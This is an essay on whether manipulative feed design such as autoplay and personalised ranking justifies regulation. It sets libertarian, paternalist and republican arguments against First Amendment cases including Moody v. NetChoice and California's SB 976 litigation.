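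People might still welcome those 12 minutes, since they can watch more than they planned and be glad they did. The company would therefore show them the result and ask whether they want autoplay the following evening. If most say yes, the feature is engaging. If most turn it off, and the extra viewing came mainly from them, then autoplay had kept them watching without a decision they would stand by, which would satisfy the first condition.

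Whether the second condition is met again depends on why the company kept the feature. The company was manipulating viewers if it kept the feature to make them watch for longer than they had meant to. If it kept the feature because viewers enjoyed not having to touch the screen, it wasn't manipulating them, though they may still regret the evening.

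## Judge whether manipulation defeats the claim to be left alone

Suppose a company runs the autoplay experiment and finds that most of the extra viewing comes from people who would have stopped if asked. Suppose its records also show that it kept the feature for that reason. Under Pepp and colleagues' proposal, autoplay manipulated those viewers. A libertarian can accept this and still ask why the state should intervene.

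The viewer and the company both want to be left alone. The viewer wants to be free to watch what she likes, and the company wants to be free to offer it to her however it chooses. If the company manipulates her, it has done something wrong, but she doesn't lose her freedom because somebody abused it, just as someone cheated by a car dealer may still buy another car. So manipulation can defeat the company's claim and leave the viewer's intact. A legislator who argues that users must be kept off the app because they are being manipulated confuses the company's claim with the users'.

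### How manipulation could justify a law

The critic's argument runs as follows.

1. The state must leave adults alone when their choices are voluntary enough to count as their own.
2. Manipulation makes a choice less voluntary.
3. Platforms manipulate some adults into some of their use.
4. So the state need not leave that use alone.

A legislator may act on this conclusion to protect the viewer from a choice that isn't really the viewer's own, which is soft paternalism. Or she may act to stop the company from wronging the viewer, as she would stop a pickpocket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism limits the term to interference that a person would prefer to avoid and that is justified solely by making that person better off. Stopping a wrong isn't paternalism in this sense, and many libertarians can accept it.

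Either reason can apply without the other. If a man is too tired at midnight to decide properly but nobody has manipulated him, only soft paternalism could apply. Manipulation can also leave someone better off. In an invented case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. He may have been right to do it, but it would have been better to find another way. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that some wrong remains because a manipulator uses another person's ability to make decisions as a tool for the manipulator's own ends.

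The second step in the argument is the weakest, though medical ethicists widely accept it. They hold that a patient hasn't validly consented to an operation if the doctor manipulated her into agreeing. But the philosopher Sarah Buss points out that manipulators usually need their targets to choose, as Iago relies on Othello to decide to kill Desdemona. Buss argues that if the target still makes the choice, the manipulator hasn't taken away the target's autonomy. The usual reply is that false beliefs and pressure make it harder for people to achieve the ends they have chosen, even when they still make the choice. Buss's argument doesn't defend autoplay, because some viewers never make a choice at all, even though they may believe nothing false.

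Even if autoplay makes viewing less voluntary, the viewing may still be voluntary *enough*. The subtler manipulations that Feinberg says can spoil a choice are subliminal suggestion, post-hypnotic suggestion and "sleep-teaching", all far stronger than a five-second countdown. He required a choice to be more voluntary only when more was at stake, so if autoplay takes up twelve minutes of someone's time, soft paternalism justifies little more than asking them a question.

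The comparison with medicine is also limited, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent to make cutting her open something other than assault, while a company doesn't need anyone's permission to make a video available. So showing that a viewer never really agreed to the next video doesn't show that the company trespassed on anything of hers, unless it used her supposed agreement to take something, such as data or a subscription fee.

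### If only force and fraud count

A strict libertarian will say that this last point settles the matter. *Can Libertarianism Sustain a Fraud Standard?* (Child, 1994) describes the usual libertarian view that adults with normal capacities must be free to make any market transaction that involves neither force nor fraud. Autoplay involves neither. But Child doubts that libertarians can justify prohibiting fraud, and this doubt matters here because a fraud victim hands over the money without being forced.

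One defence of the fraud rule, from an Econlib post (2009), is that fraud is a way of taking property. If you pay $2,000 for a projector and the seller gives you a box of straw, he is using your money without your consent, since you agreed to part with it only if you got the projector. A skilled pickpocket also takes property without violence, and his victim may never notice.

Ferguson (2018), in *Can Libertarians Get Away with Fraud?*, argues that libertarianism by itself neither prohibits deceitful exchanges nor makes them invalid. Libertarians can call them invalid only by borrowing a theory of right and wrong from outside libertarianism. If Ferguson is correct, the reply "only force and fraud" is much weaker than it sounds, because anyone who borrows a principle to condemn fraud has to explain why it doesn't also condemn manipulation.

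Nozick's own remarks may also allow a rule that sellers must ask first. *Trading on Ignorance* quotes a passage in which he contrasts fraud with voluntary exchange and gifts, and adds that the rules for transferring property also depend on "particular conventional details fixed upon in a given society". He presumably meant things like the form of a contract. But if convention helps settle what counts as a proper transfer, a society could make asking first one of its conventions.

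The projector account is narrow enough to cause trouble even in easy cases. The customer who bought a coat because the site falsely told her it was almost sold out still received what she paid for. Unless she had made her payment conditional on the coat's being scarce, the seller kept his side of the bargain. An article on fraud in Mises Wire warns against treating every lie as fraud, and notes that people have stretched the word to cover plagiarism and even the existence of corporations. A libertarian who heeds this warning may have to conclude that the coat seller committed no fraud. Most people would find that hard to accept, which is a reason to widen the account.

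Feeds are a harder case still, because most users pay no money. A libertarian could reply that people own their labour as well as their money. If a man gets you to paint his fence by promising wages he never means to pay, he has taken your labour on a condition he didn't meet. An evening of someone's attention is a little like that labour, since the company sells it to advertisers. But for the comparison to hold, the company would have to have made the user a promise about the evening and broken it.

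Manipulation sometimes defeats the claim to be left alone. An app may offer a setting that stops autoplay at ten and then ignore it, or label a feed "newest first" while moving sponsored posts to the top. It may announce that a friend is waiting for a reply when no friend has written. A libertarian can support banning all of these as fraud or breach of contract, without any theory of manipulation, at least when the user gave something in return. Such a law would be useful, but it would not cover ordinary autoplay, or a true message that the app holds back until the recipient is tired, because the company says nothing false in either case.

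A company's silence is the difficult case for libertarians. Suppose a company keeps using a ranking that it knows works mainly on people who are trying to stop using the platform, and tells nobody. Some libertarians think buyers should look out for themselves and will see no fraud. Others think a buyer consents only to what he reasonably believed he was buying. They may compare the company to a dealer who knows a car's brakes are failing and doesn't mention it.

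The philosopher Sophie Gibert offers the strict libertarian some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself and that, when it is wrong, it infringes some other right. If she is right, a critic who wants a law against autoplay has to say which right autoplay infringes. Sunstein proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, but a libertarian will want a reason to accept that right other than the wish to regulate manipulators.

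### Would the state be worse?

Other libertarians admit that manipulation is wrong even when it isn't fraud, but object to making the state responsible for stopping it. According to a review by the Independent Institute, Mark White's *The Manipulation of Choice* (2013) criticises policies that use the state's coercive power to steer people towards what officials think is best, while letting anyone opt out fairly easily. For example, officials might require shops to keep soft drinks and cigarettes at the back.

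The worry is reasonable, because a state can tax, fine and imprison people, and leaving it is much harder than deleting an app. Some of the platforms' critics share this worry. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue that the problems with platforms mostly call for a stronger central authority. But they add that the only option worse than leaving this power with technology companies would be to give national governments the same access to people's digital lives.

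However, this argument is about remedies, and it doesn't give the company permission to go on manipulating people. Police officers sometimes lie to suspects, but that doesn't entitle car dealers to lie to customers. The argument is strong against letting a ministry set ranking weights, since its officials could promote whatever suited the government. It is much weaker against the test rule, under which officials don't choose posts or learn what anyone watches.

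### Knowing how the feed works, and staying

Someone who knows that a video app is designed to keep her watching, and opens it every evening anyway, has arguably consented to the attempt. People often consent to manipulation. Horror film audiences pay to be frightened by tricks of music and lighting, and a card player expects the others to bluff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such manipulation isn't wrong at all. Plenty of adults open a feed in the same spirit, hoping it will hold their attention for an hour.

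But knowing about an influence doesn't always protect people from it, because, as Benn and Lazar note, many weaknesses in our thinking affect us just as much when we know about them. A gambler may understand why a slot machine pays out at unpredictable intervals and still keep pulling the lever.

It is also unclear what the user has consented to. Feinberg treated consent as an act, in words or a gesture that others understand as permission, and distinguished it from a liking or wish that others infer. A viewer who has never touched the autoplay setting may like autoplay, but she hasn't consented to it in this sense. She did open the app, but she might just as well have done that to watch one video.

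Benn and Lazar also raise a problem about consent to the use of personal data. A company may be able to train a model on data from as few as a fifth of the population and then draw sensitive conclusions about everyone else. Once enough other people have shared their data, you gain almost nothing by withholding yours, and the only real way to refuse is to stay offline. Benn and Lazar assume that agreeing without a reasonable alternative doesn't change what others may do to you, and conclude that such consent is worth little.

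That argument is much stronger for data than for autoplay. A person who turns autoplay off gets the whole benefit, whatever others do. The libertarian's appeal to consent therefore works for adults who understand the feature and have chosen it, but not for those who have never decided. The appeal also fits the test rule rather well, since switching autoplay on is much better evidence of consent than never having turned it off. The libertarian can still object that the state should not compel the company to obtain that consent.

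### Small effects on a great many people

Benn and Lazar don't think the individual user has much of a complaint. In their view, manipulation is more serious when it is more likely to work and when the result is worse for the person, and automated influence usually rates low on both. They worry more about what they call stochastic manipulation, which has a small chance of changing any one person but a noticeable effect on a large group.

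Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform supports a candidate and sends 20 million of her likely supporters a message designed to frighten them into voting. One in 500 votes only because of the message. The candidate gains 40,000 votes, which could settle a close election, even though each recipient had only a 0.2% chance of being moved and nobody could identify those who were.

Benn and Lazar argue that the platform hasn't gravely wronged any of the 40,000. If each of them had as serious a complaint as someone a manipulator had singled out for a trick that was sure to work, the other 19.96 million, who ignored the message, would have almost as serious a complaint, because a failed attempt to manipulate someone is nearly as bad as a successful attempt with the same odds. That is absurd, so the wrong to each person must be fairly small.

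One objection is that the platform knew about 40,000 people would give in, even if it didn't know which ones. We don't excuse a drug company for hiding a side effect just because it affects only one patient in 500. But the comparison depends on the side effect being a serious injury, and for most people one vote cast in fright isn't one.

The remaining objection, according to Benn and Lazar, is to power. A few people can influence whole populations, and nobody has authorised them to. Suspicion of manipulation also does damage, even if the influence hardly works, because people who believe that some of their fellow citizens are being controlled have little reason to argue with them in good faith. By the same reasoning, critics who exaggerate the power of feeds do some harm.

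The argument from scale is weaker when applied to wasted evenings. If autoplay adds 12 unwanted minutes to the evenings of 100 million people, the total is 20 million hours a night, but each person loses only 12 minutes. A bank that took one cent from each of 100 million accounts would steal a million dollars, and it would be stealing because each cent belonged to somebody. Scale makes an established wrong more important, but it doesn't make adding 12 minutes to someone's evening wrong in the first place.

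Benn and Lazar partly accept this. They say that objections to the distribution of power don't rest on any individual's rights, and that a community has to decide together what distribution it wants. A libertarian denies that a majority may decide this for everyone else, and better evidence about feeds won't resolve that disagreement.

### Depending on the company's goodwill

Republican theorists (named for ancient Rome, not the American party) think that someone can lose freedom without anybody interfering. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. They consider the slave unfree because everything he does depends on his master's permission.

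In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interfering with someone's choice as removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Misrepresenting an option includes manipulating your understanding of it. In Pettit's account, somebody *dominates* you in a choice if they have the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not they use it. For example, an employer who could fire you for your political opinions dominates you even if they let you speak freely at election time.

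People who use X can currently switch to the feed of accounts they follow, but only because the company lets them, and it could remove the tab tomorrow. On Pettit's account, they have latitude in that choice but not freedom. A law that guaranteed the unpersonalised feed would change this, even if the company never meant to take it away. This supports part of the test rule without requiring evidence of manipulation.

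In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies the theory to feeds and advertising. In one of his examples, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because advertisements for rings would otherwise appear on his other devices and might spoil the surprise. The advertisers haven't interfered with his plans, but he is already adapting his behaviour to a power he can't control. Hamilton thinks users need ways to hold companies to account, which Pettit calls "antipower".

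The ring shopper's trouble is fairly minor, and Pettit's theory limits how much it matters. Pettit considers domination clearly objectionable only when it threatens basic liberties, such as communicating, associating with others and managing one's own affairs. People may need no protection against interference that imposes only trivial penalties. A company's power to decide whether a campaigner can reach her own followers might threaten a basic liberty, but its power to start another cooking video doesn't. The republican case is therefore much stronger for controlling how platforms rank content than for turning off autoplay.

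Libertarians can object that this notion of power is far too broad, since it would also cover a baker who can stop selling your favourite loaf whenever he likes. The philosopher Niko Kolodny similarly argues that any group of people could band together and interfere with you, so everyone seems to be always dominated. Pettit replies that an agent who has the power now is different from an agent who might come to exist. Your neighbours would first have to organise, whereas the company already controls the feed and knows that it does.

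The baker example is a better objection than the imaginary conspiracy. The baker's power is harmless mostly because customers can go to another baker. Kolodny thinks inequalities of power matter less when they are limited in scope and easy to escape, and that seems right for platforms too. The republican must then return to the question of how easily people can leave.

Republican theorists such as Pettit hold that the state can also dominate its citizens. A regulator with unchecked control over ranking would itself dominate users, but a fixed rule that each user can reverse for herself would not.

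### Sermons, novels and advertisements

The libertarian says that if manipulation justifies a law, the state may also regulate sermons and novels. A preacher uses music and descriptions of hell to bring people forward before they can reconsider. A novelist ends every chapter on a crisis so that readers who meant to sleep keep reading. An advertiser shows a car on an empty mountain road. In each case people act partly without deliberating, and all three use their methods partly for that reason. These influences seem to meet Pepp and colleagues' two conditions about as well as autoplay does.

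A critic can accept that all of these are manipulative and still deny that a law should follow. Marcia Baron defends a view of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She holds that manipulation is presumably wrong, but that in some settings the presumption fails completely, and in others something more important outweighs it. Shlomo Cohen doesn't think manipulation is even typically bad, because people use it all the time to calm one another's nerves and get through awkward conversations. This lets the critic exempt the novel, but she can then no longer object to a feature just because it is manipulative. She also has to argue that the harm is serious, or that the audience didn't come for the manipulation.

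She might point instead to personalisation, but that is a difference of degree, as with newspapers. Benn and Lazar concede that tailored messages aren't very different from other advertising, which has always exploited people's biases, and that habit-forming apps may be no more manipulative than video games. Any threshold that includes feeds will probably include some games.

The best reply depends on what the proposed law would do. A duty to ask people first would hardly affect novels, because someone who opens a thriller has already asked for suspense. Most people who walk into a church have also chosen what it offers. The duty would affect autoplay on a film-streaming service, which seems right. A ban on autoplay is harder to defend, because its supporters would have to explain why cliffhangers should stay legal.

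So the objection weakens the case for bans more than the case for the test rule, though it weakens both. Someone who installs TikTok is asking for personalised ranking, much as the thriller reader is asking for suspense, because the service offers little else. She may not be asking for the videos to keep playing without her input. On this point, the case for applying the rule to autoplay is stronger than the case for applying it to ranking.

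### Harm to other people needs no such argument

Suppose a man watches videos that urge violence and then attacks a stranger. The stranger has the same complaint whether the man searched for the videos or a recommender system led him to them. A legislator who wants to prevent such attacks can rely on the harm principle. She needs evidence that a kind of ranking makes attacks more likely, but not that it manipulated anybody.

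The two arguments are easy to confuse because the same feed can manipulate its users and harm other people. Benn and Lazar think the worst manipulation online comes from other users, who gain an audience through engagement optimisation. The invented election is also partly a case of harm to others, since the people who lose it may never have seen the message. But evidence for one argument doesn't support the other. Proof that political ranking endangers strangers is no reason to switch off autoplay for cooking videos, and an app may manipulate its viewers without harming anyone else.

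### Four users and the test rule

Four adults use the same video app for about the same number of hours.

- **Ruth** watches gardening and comedy all evening. She knows why the company designed the app as it did, and says she has never enjoyed her evenings more.
- **Owen** regrets his viewing most mornings. Each night he decides, knowing this, that he would rather carry on.
- **Leila** set the app to stop at ten. An update cancelled the setting, although the screen still shows it as on.
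- **Sam** finds the app tedious. He stays because his running club arranges everything there.

| | A strict libertarian would permit | A soft paternalist would permit | A hard paternalist would permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Nothing | Making sure she has the facts | A limit on her use, if it harms her enough |
| Owen | Enforcing any limit he has contracted for | Offering him a pause or a limit that he can refuse | A limit he can't refuse, or a ban on the feature |
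| Leila | Action against the company for fraud or breach | Stopping the deceit and restoring her setting | The same, plus a limit if she would still harm herself |
| Sam | Nothing | Nothing, since he knows what he is choosing | Making the whole club leave, if that helps its members enough |

Ruth is the clearest case. The hard paternalist has to show that her evenings are bad for her and explain why her own opinion of them should count for so little.

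Owen's case is harder. Feinberg thought that someone who acts against his own standards out of weakness may still be acting voluntarily, so regret alone doesn't license a soft paternalist to stop him. Hamilton quotes Pettit's remark that an alcoholic may thank you for locking the drinks cupboard, but it matters whether he asked you to. If Owen gives a friend the key, the friend who refuses to return it at midnight is carrying out Owen's instructions, whereas the state would be locking the cupboard uninvited. But if the app had learned when Owen's resolve usually fails and timed its notifications accordingly, the soft paternalist could forbid that, because she would be restraining the company and not Owen.

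All three would normally intervene on Leila's behalf, though the strict libertarian may hesitate if she gave the company nothing in return for the setting. If she learns the truth and decides to let the videos run anyway, only the hard paternalist would stop her.

The pressure on Sam comes from his friends. Like Feinberg's prisoner, he has poor alternatives but can still choose voluntarily among them. The answer would change if the company had caused the pressure, say by inventing warnings about events he was about to miss. A law that helped the club to leave together might be justified on grounds other than manipulation, as the ban on duelling was.

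The test rule would do little for any of them. Ruth would change her settings once, and the strict libertarian would say that the state had inconvenienced her and overruled the company over a problem she doesn't have. Owen would probably switch autoplay on during the first evening. The rule makes him decide only once, but his difficulty returns every night. Leila needs a law against false settings more than a new default. The rule wouldn't help Sam, whose club would still be on the app.

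The rule would mainly help other viewers who have never thought about autoplay and would leave it off if that were the default. A soft paternalist can support the rule for their sake, provided there are enough of them and avoiding the extra viewing matters enough to them to justify a small nuisance for Ruth.

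## Check whether the rule restricts speech

The test rule deletes no posts and any adult can undo it, but it changes which posts people see first. If ranking counts as speech, a court could strike down the rule even if legislators had a good reason for it. A state that ordered newspapers to print articles in the order they arrived would plainly be interfering with the press, even though readers could still find every article. Platforms say a rule about their feeds interferes with their speech in the same way.

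Under this defence, a company that edits its feed can claim an editor's freedom, but it can't also claim to run a neutral channel. It would look more neutral if its feed only reflected what each user wants, but then it may not have expressed anything that free speech protects.

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to restrict speech. Judges applying it ask whether a law regulates expression and, if so, whether the law depends on what the expression says. If it does, the law must pass strict scrutiny, which means the government has to show that nothing less restrictive would achieve a very important aim, and few laws pass. A law that regulates expression regardless of its message faces intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without restricting much more speech than necessary.

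### A feed as an opinion page

In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws limiting what large platforms could do with posts they disliked. The Texas law forbade platforms to remove, demote or label a post because of its viewpoint. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), because NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, had challenged the laws as a whole and nobody had worked out how they applied to services such as direct messages.

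Five justices also explained why Texas probably couldn't enforce its law against Facebook's main feed or YouTube's homepage. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the companies combine other people's posts into their own product, as the editor of an opinion page does. They publish standards for which posts they disfavour and write software to apply them. Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its feed in one quarter of 2021. The companies accept nearly everything else, but that made no difference, because the Court had already let parade organisers turn away one group after welcoming almost everyone.

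Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives. Kagan replied that a state may not change a private speaker's choices to get a better balance of views. A legislator who defended the test rule by citing the experiments showing that ranking shifts political opinions would be making an argument much like Texas's. She would be safer arguing that people lose time they meant to keep, because that reason applies equally to cooking videos and campaign speeches.

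Kagan added in a footnote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained why such feeds might be different. If people decide to remove posts supporting a candidate and write software to find them, the First Amendment protects that decision, even if the software does nearly all the deleting. Barrett left open whether a human being has still chosen to express anything when an algorithm just shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like, or when the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine what is hateful.

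The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reads the decision as protecting personalised feeds when the company applies its own content rules, with or without software. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed only with sending the cases back, wanted lower courts to keep considering whether platforms are common carriers, which are businesses, such as transport and communications networks, that the law can require to serve everyone. Common-carrier status would legally require platforms to be neutral channels, whether or not they are now.

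### When a recommendation becomes the company's own speech

Eight weeks after Moody, another court relied on the decision in ruling against a platform. A girl named Nylah Anderson had died after TikTok's For You page showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which dares people to choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother sued TikTok, which invoked Section 230, a federal law that generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. The trial judge dismissed the case.

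In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (2024), the Third Circuit revived a lawsuit that sought to hold TikTok liable for a death. The judges reasoned that if curating a feed is the company's own speech under the First Amendment, it must also be the company's own speech under Section 230, which protects companies only from liability for other people's speech. In a passage quoted by TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, they called TikTok's recommendation its own "expressive activity". The decision didn't find TikTok liable for the death, but TikTok could no longer use Section 230 to end the case early.

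The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak?* says the result is that the more firmly a company claims its ranking as speech, the less protection it has from lawsuits over that ranking. Goldman (2024) argues in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* that such suits hold the wrong party responsible. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which often argues for regulating platforms, approved of the outcome but not the reasoning. EPIC's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* argues that the claim concerned a harmful design that pushed dangerous videos at vulnerable users, so the judges did not need to call the design speech.

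Goldman's side has a good point about Section 230, which exists partly so that services can sort and remove users' posts without becoming liable for the ones they keep. If sorting posts turned them into the company's own speech, the companies that moderate most carefully might lose the most protection. The law professor Jane Bambauer reports that most courts have treated recommending as part of the moderation that Section 230 covers. In *Is Internet Content Too Engaging?* (2025), she compares recommending to an editor deciding which stories go at the top of the front page.

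### California's "mirror"

The most direct answer so far to Barrett's question comes from a dispute over California's SB 976, which bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers most feeds that rank other users' posts using information about the viewer. Feeds made up only of accounts the user has asked to follow are exempt.

NetChoice challenged the law and mostly lost in September 2025. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Nelson (2025) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, that recommender systems lie on a spectrum. A system is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out people's editorial directions, and one that just gives users what they appear to want probably isn't expressive. The judges couldn't place NetChoice's members on that spectrum without learning how each company's software worked,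 so the companies had to make their own cases.

Meta, Google and TikTok then challenged the law in court. In its complaint, Meta (2025) said that its feeds reflect its values and policies, and that ordering posts involves "expressive choices". On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that the companies were unlikely to win. In *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Davila described a personalised feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Davila said that a platform promotes cat videos because software predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good. A decision to ban posts about self-harm, by contrast, expresses a moral judgement, he said.

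Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that a few judges have acted as if the Supreme Court had settled the question of recommendations, which it left open. The article also argues that it is absurd for a company to have a constitutional right to hide a video but not to recommend it.

The cat example is weaker than it looks. A newspaper editor may think horoscopes are nonsense and print them because readers like them, but nobody would let the state ban the horoscope page for that reason. Likewise, a bookseller who tells a customer "you might like this" about a book she disliked is still speaking, though her message is a simple one.

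Davila's best reply would be that the editor and the bookseller each picked something, while nobody at the company picked the cat video, and perhaps nobody there has seen it. Judges can reasonably differ on whether that matters, which is Barrett's question again. But "mirror" is a poor description of a feed, because what the feed shows depends partly on the company's choices. In the earlier example of the holiday photograph and the argument about parking, the company reversed the order by changing one weight.

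The companies appealed. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that in late August a federal judge again refused to block the law. The companies then turned to the Ninth Circuit, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) covers the last reported step, a brief of 6 October in which California's attorney general argued that personalised feeds are addictive and harm children. The Ninth Circuit could still reject the mirror theory, so a legislator shouldn't draft a law that depends on that theory.

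### Can a company be both an editor and a mirror?

A company can edit at one step of ranking and predict at another, so the dilemma is wrong to assume that a feed is all one thing. Facebook demotes posts that break its rules on hate speech because people at the company have decided that such posts deserve less attention. But its system can estimate that a user has an 8% chance of commenting on a post about parking without anyone deciding how much attention posts about parking deserve. Meta can claim protection for the demotion without calling the estimate speech. EPIC, which supports SB 976, draws much the same distinction. It thinks demoting racist posts is likely to be expressive, but showing people whatever similar users spent the most time on is not.

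The weights are the hard case, because people decide how much each prediction counts. Giving comments a high weight because they bring people back is a business decision, but doing so because the company thinks conversation is more valuable than silent watching is closer to an editorial one. Two companies could choose the same weight for these different reasons, so a judge would need evidence of why each one chose it.

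Companies can say both that they edit and that they show people what they like, as long as they mean different parts of the system. They contradict themselves only if they say both about the same part, for instance by telling one judge that the weights express their values and another that the weights merely pass on users' wishes.

A feed that expresses nothing isn't necessarily neutral. A slot machine carries no message, but its owner wants people to keep playing. Similarly, a recommender system could count as merely reflecting its users under the First Amendment and still serve the company's interest in longer sessions.

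A state that tells a judge the feed only reflects users' interests, and tells voters the feed manipulates them, has to explain how both can be true. It can consistently say that the system has no message but is very good at finding what people will keep watching, whether or not they would choose to. In that case, the feed doesn't simply reflect what users want, and the state should stop saying it does.

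### The users' right to receive posts

Even if ranking isn't the company's speech, the posts in the feed are other people's speech, and readers have rights too. In *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026), the EFF describes a brief it filed in the appeal with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. The three groups argue that SB 976 violates young users' rights by denying them tools for finding speech. Bambauer similarly thinks that ranking deserves protection for the users' sake, if not the platform's. Nobody can read everything, so a right to receive information may be worth little without a way to find it.

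This free-speech argument suits a libertarian best because it rests on the user's liberty rather than the company's. It also avoids the dilemma. If a feed mirrors people's interests, that is a reason to protect their access to it.

Nelson answered that SB 976 leaves every post available, since minors can still search for posts or follow the people who make them. That is true, but someone who would enjoy a stranger's bread-making videos can't search for a person she has never heard of. The answer is better for the test rule, because she could turn recommendations back on by changing a setting.

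A libertarian can reply with *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which concerned a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down even though any adult could get the mail by returning the card. So a state can't defend a default merely by pointing out that people can reverse it.

But the law in *Lamont* singled out political material, and people had to ask the government for it, which could frighten them. The test rule applies to every subject, and the user gives her answer to the company. The rule would be closer to *Lamont* if the state recorded who had switched personalised ranking on, or if the rule applied only to feeds that carried politics.

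### Is design speech?

Legislators have tried to avoid these problems by regulating an app's design rather than its content. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University who came to the subject from studying drug addiction, defended this approach on a podcast with Volokh and Bambauer. He would examine each feature separately, asking whether it expresses anything, whether it amounts to gambling (which the First Amendment doesn't protect), whether the rule depends on content, and how strong the state's reasons are.

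In Lawrence's view, a law against showing pro-anorexia posts regulates expression, but a law against timing notifications in certain ways, or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, may not. He compares these methods to a claw machine that seems to catch a toy but drops it at the last moment, because a near miss makes people want to play again. Lawsuits allege that platforms use similar tricks. Lawrence suggests that the timing isn't expression because the company never displays it to users, who don't know it is happening.

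Hiddenness can't be the whole reason, because editing a newspaper also involves discarding stories that readers never see. A better argument for Lawrence's conclusion is that a rule on timing doesn't change the message. In the earlier notification example, the woman would still learn about her friend's photograph, but at six in the evening instead of half past eleven. Cities may limit the volume of a concert for similar reasons, whatever the band is playing.

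Bambauer doubts that feeds are harmful enough to justify regulation even under intermediate scrutiny, where the government must prove that the harm is real and that the law will directly reduce it. She finds the research on social media and mental health too mixed to meet that standard. She also notes that the First Amendment protects nude dancing, pornography and frightening propaganda, which all hold attention well. People once blamed penny dreadfuls, comic books, radio and television for social decline, but in hindsight none seems to have caused it. She thinks people's First Amendment interest in receiving a technology might disappear if it ever overpowered their minds as some drugs do, but she doesn't believe scrolling comes close.

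She is right that a state can't restrict something merely because people find it too entertaining. But her evidence is mostly about young people's mental health, while the case for the test rule rests on adults who use an app longer than they want to. The evidence about those adults is better, but it doesn't yet link the extra use to autoplay or endless scrolling.

Bambauer also warns that rules against engaging features protect large companies from competition. She argues that TikTok challenged YouTube with a better recommender rather than more videos or users. The test rule could have this effect because Facebook could still show friends' posts to people who left personalised ranking off, while a new app whose users don't yet follow anyone would have very little to show.

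Eugene Volokh, a law professor and the podcast's other host, makes the objection about sermons a constitutional one. Churches encourage habits of prayer and ask for money, yet the state couldn't require a warning that tithing may be habit-forming. Volokh thinks people who feel manipulated by speech must generally look after themselves, except in cases such as fraud.

Lawrence replied that a state may ban a practice throughout society and apply the ban to churches too, as the Supreme Court allowed Oregon to do with the drug peyote. His argument holds only if the ban is general, and a general ban on unpredictable rewards might cover serial novels. Taking a drug is also much easier to classify as conduct, rather than speech, than arranging what people read.

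The three agreed that the state may regulate gambling, but not on what counts as gambling. Bambauer thinks it must involve money, so a game played with worthless tokens would count as expression. Lawrence would also consider whether a practice raises the same concerns about addiction. On Bambauer's view, a feed could use every technique of a slot machine and still fall outside gambling law, because people don't stake money on what the next video will be.

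### The law that forced TikTok's sale

The United States has restricted adults' access to a major platform once, partly because of fears about manipulation. In April 2024, Congress passed a law forbidding app stores and hosting companies to serve TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. The government argued that China might collect data on the app's 170 million American users and might secretly make ByteDance change what they saw.

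The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025, but relied only on the government's interest in protecting data. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny because protecting data has nothing to do with what anyone says, and they concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. A lower court had also accepted the aim of preventing covert manipulation. The Supreme Court's decision doesn't establish that a state may restrict a platform for that purpose, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

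Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result and was glad that the Court had not relied on manipulation to reach it. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote, noting that journalists and publishers also make choices their audiences can't see. This is a good answer to the claim that hidden influence alone makes a feed manipulative, because by that definition much of the press would be manipulative too. It is less effective against Pepp and colleagues' test, which is whether people act without really deciding to, because an editor who quietly drops a story doesn't keep people reading longer than they meant to.

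Foreign control also makes the case unusual. Justice Barrett had pointed out in *Moody* that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a platform may have a weaker claim than Meta if its executives abroad decide what Americans see.

TikTok went offline for American users for less than a day when the law took effect. Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement, and as president he delayed it repeatedly. In January 2026, ByteDance transferred the American business to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%, and the new company said it would retrain the recommender on American users' data. Adults therefore kept the app, and the law changed who controlled the feed but gave users no more control over it.

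### From minors to adults

No court in these cases ruled on a default for adults' feeds. Some of the reasoning about minors applies to adults anyway.

| Point in the cases about minors | For adults |
|---|---|
| Personalised ranking expresses nothing (Davila) | If this is right, the user's age makes no difference |
| The state has a strong interest in protecting young people's mental health | Much weaker, as adults may take risks with their own health |
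| A parent can lift the restriction | The adult can lift it, which is a lighter burden |
| Users have a right to receive recommended posts | At least as strong, and probably stronger |

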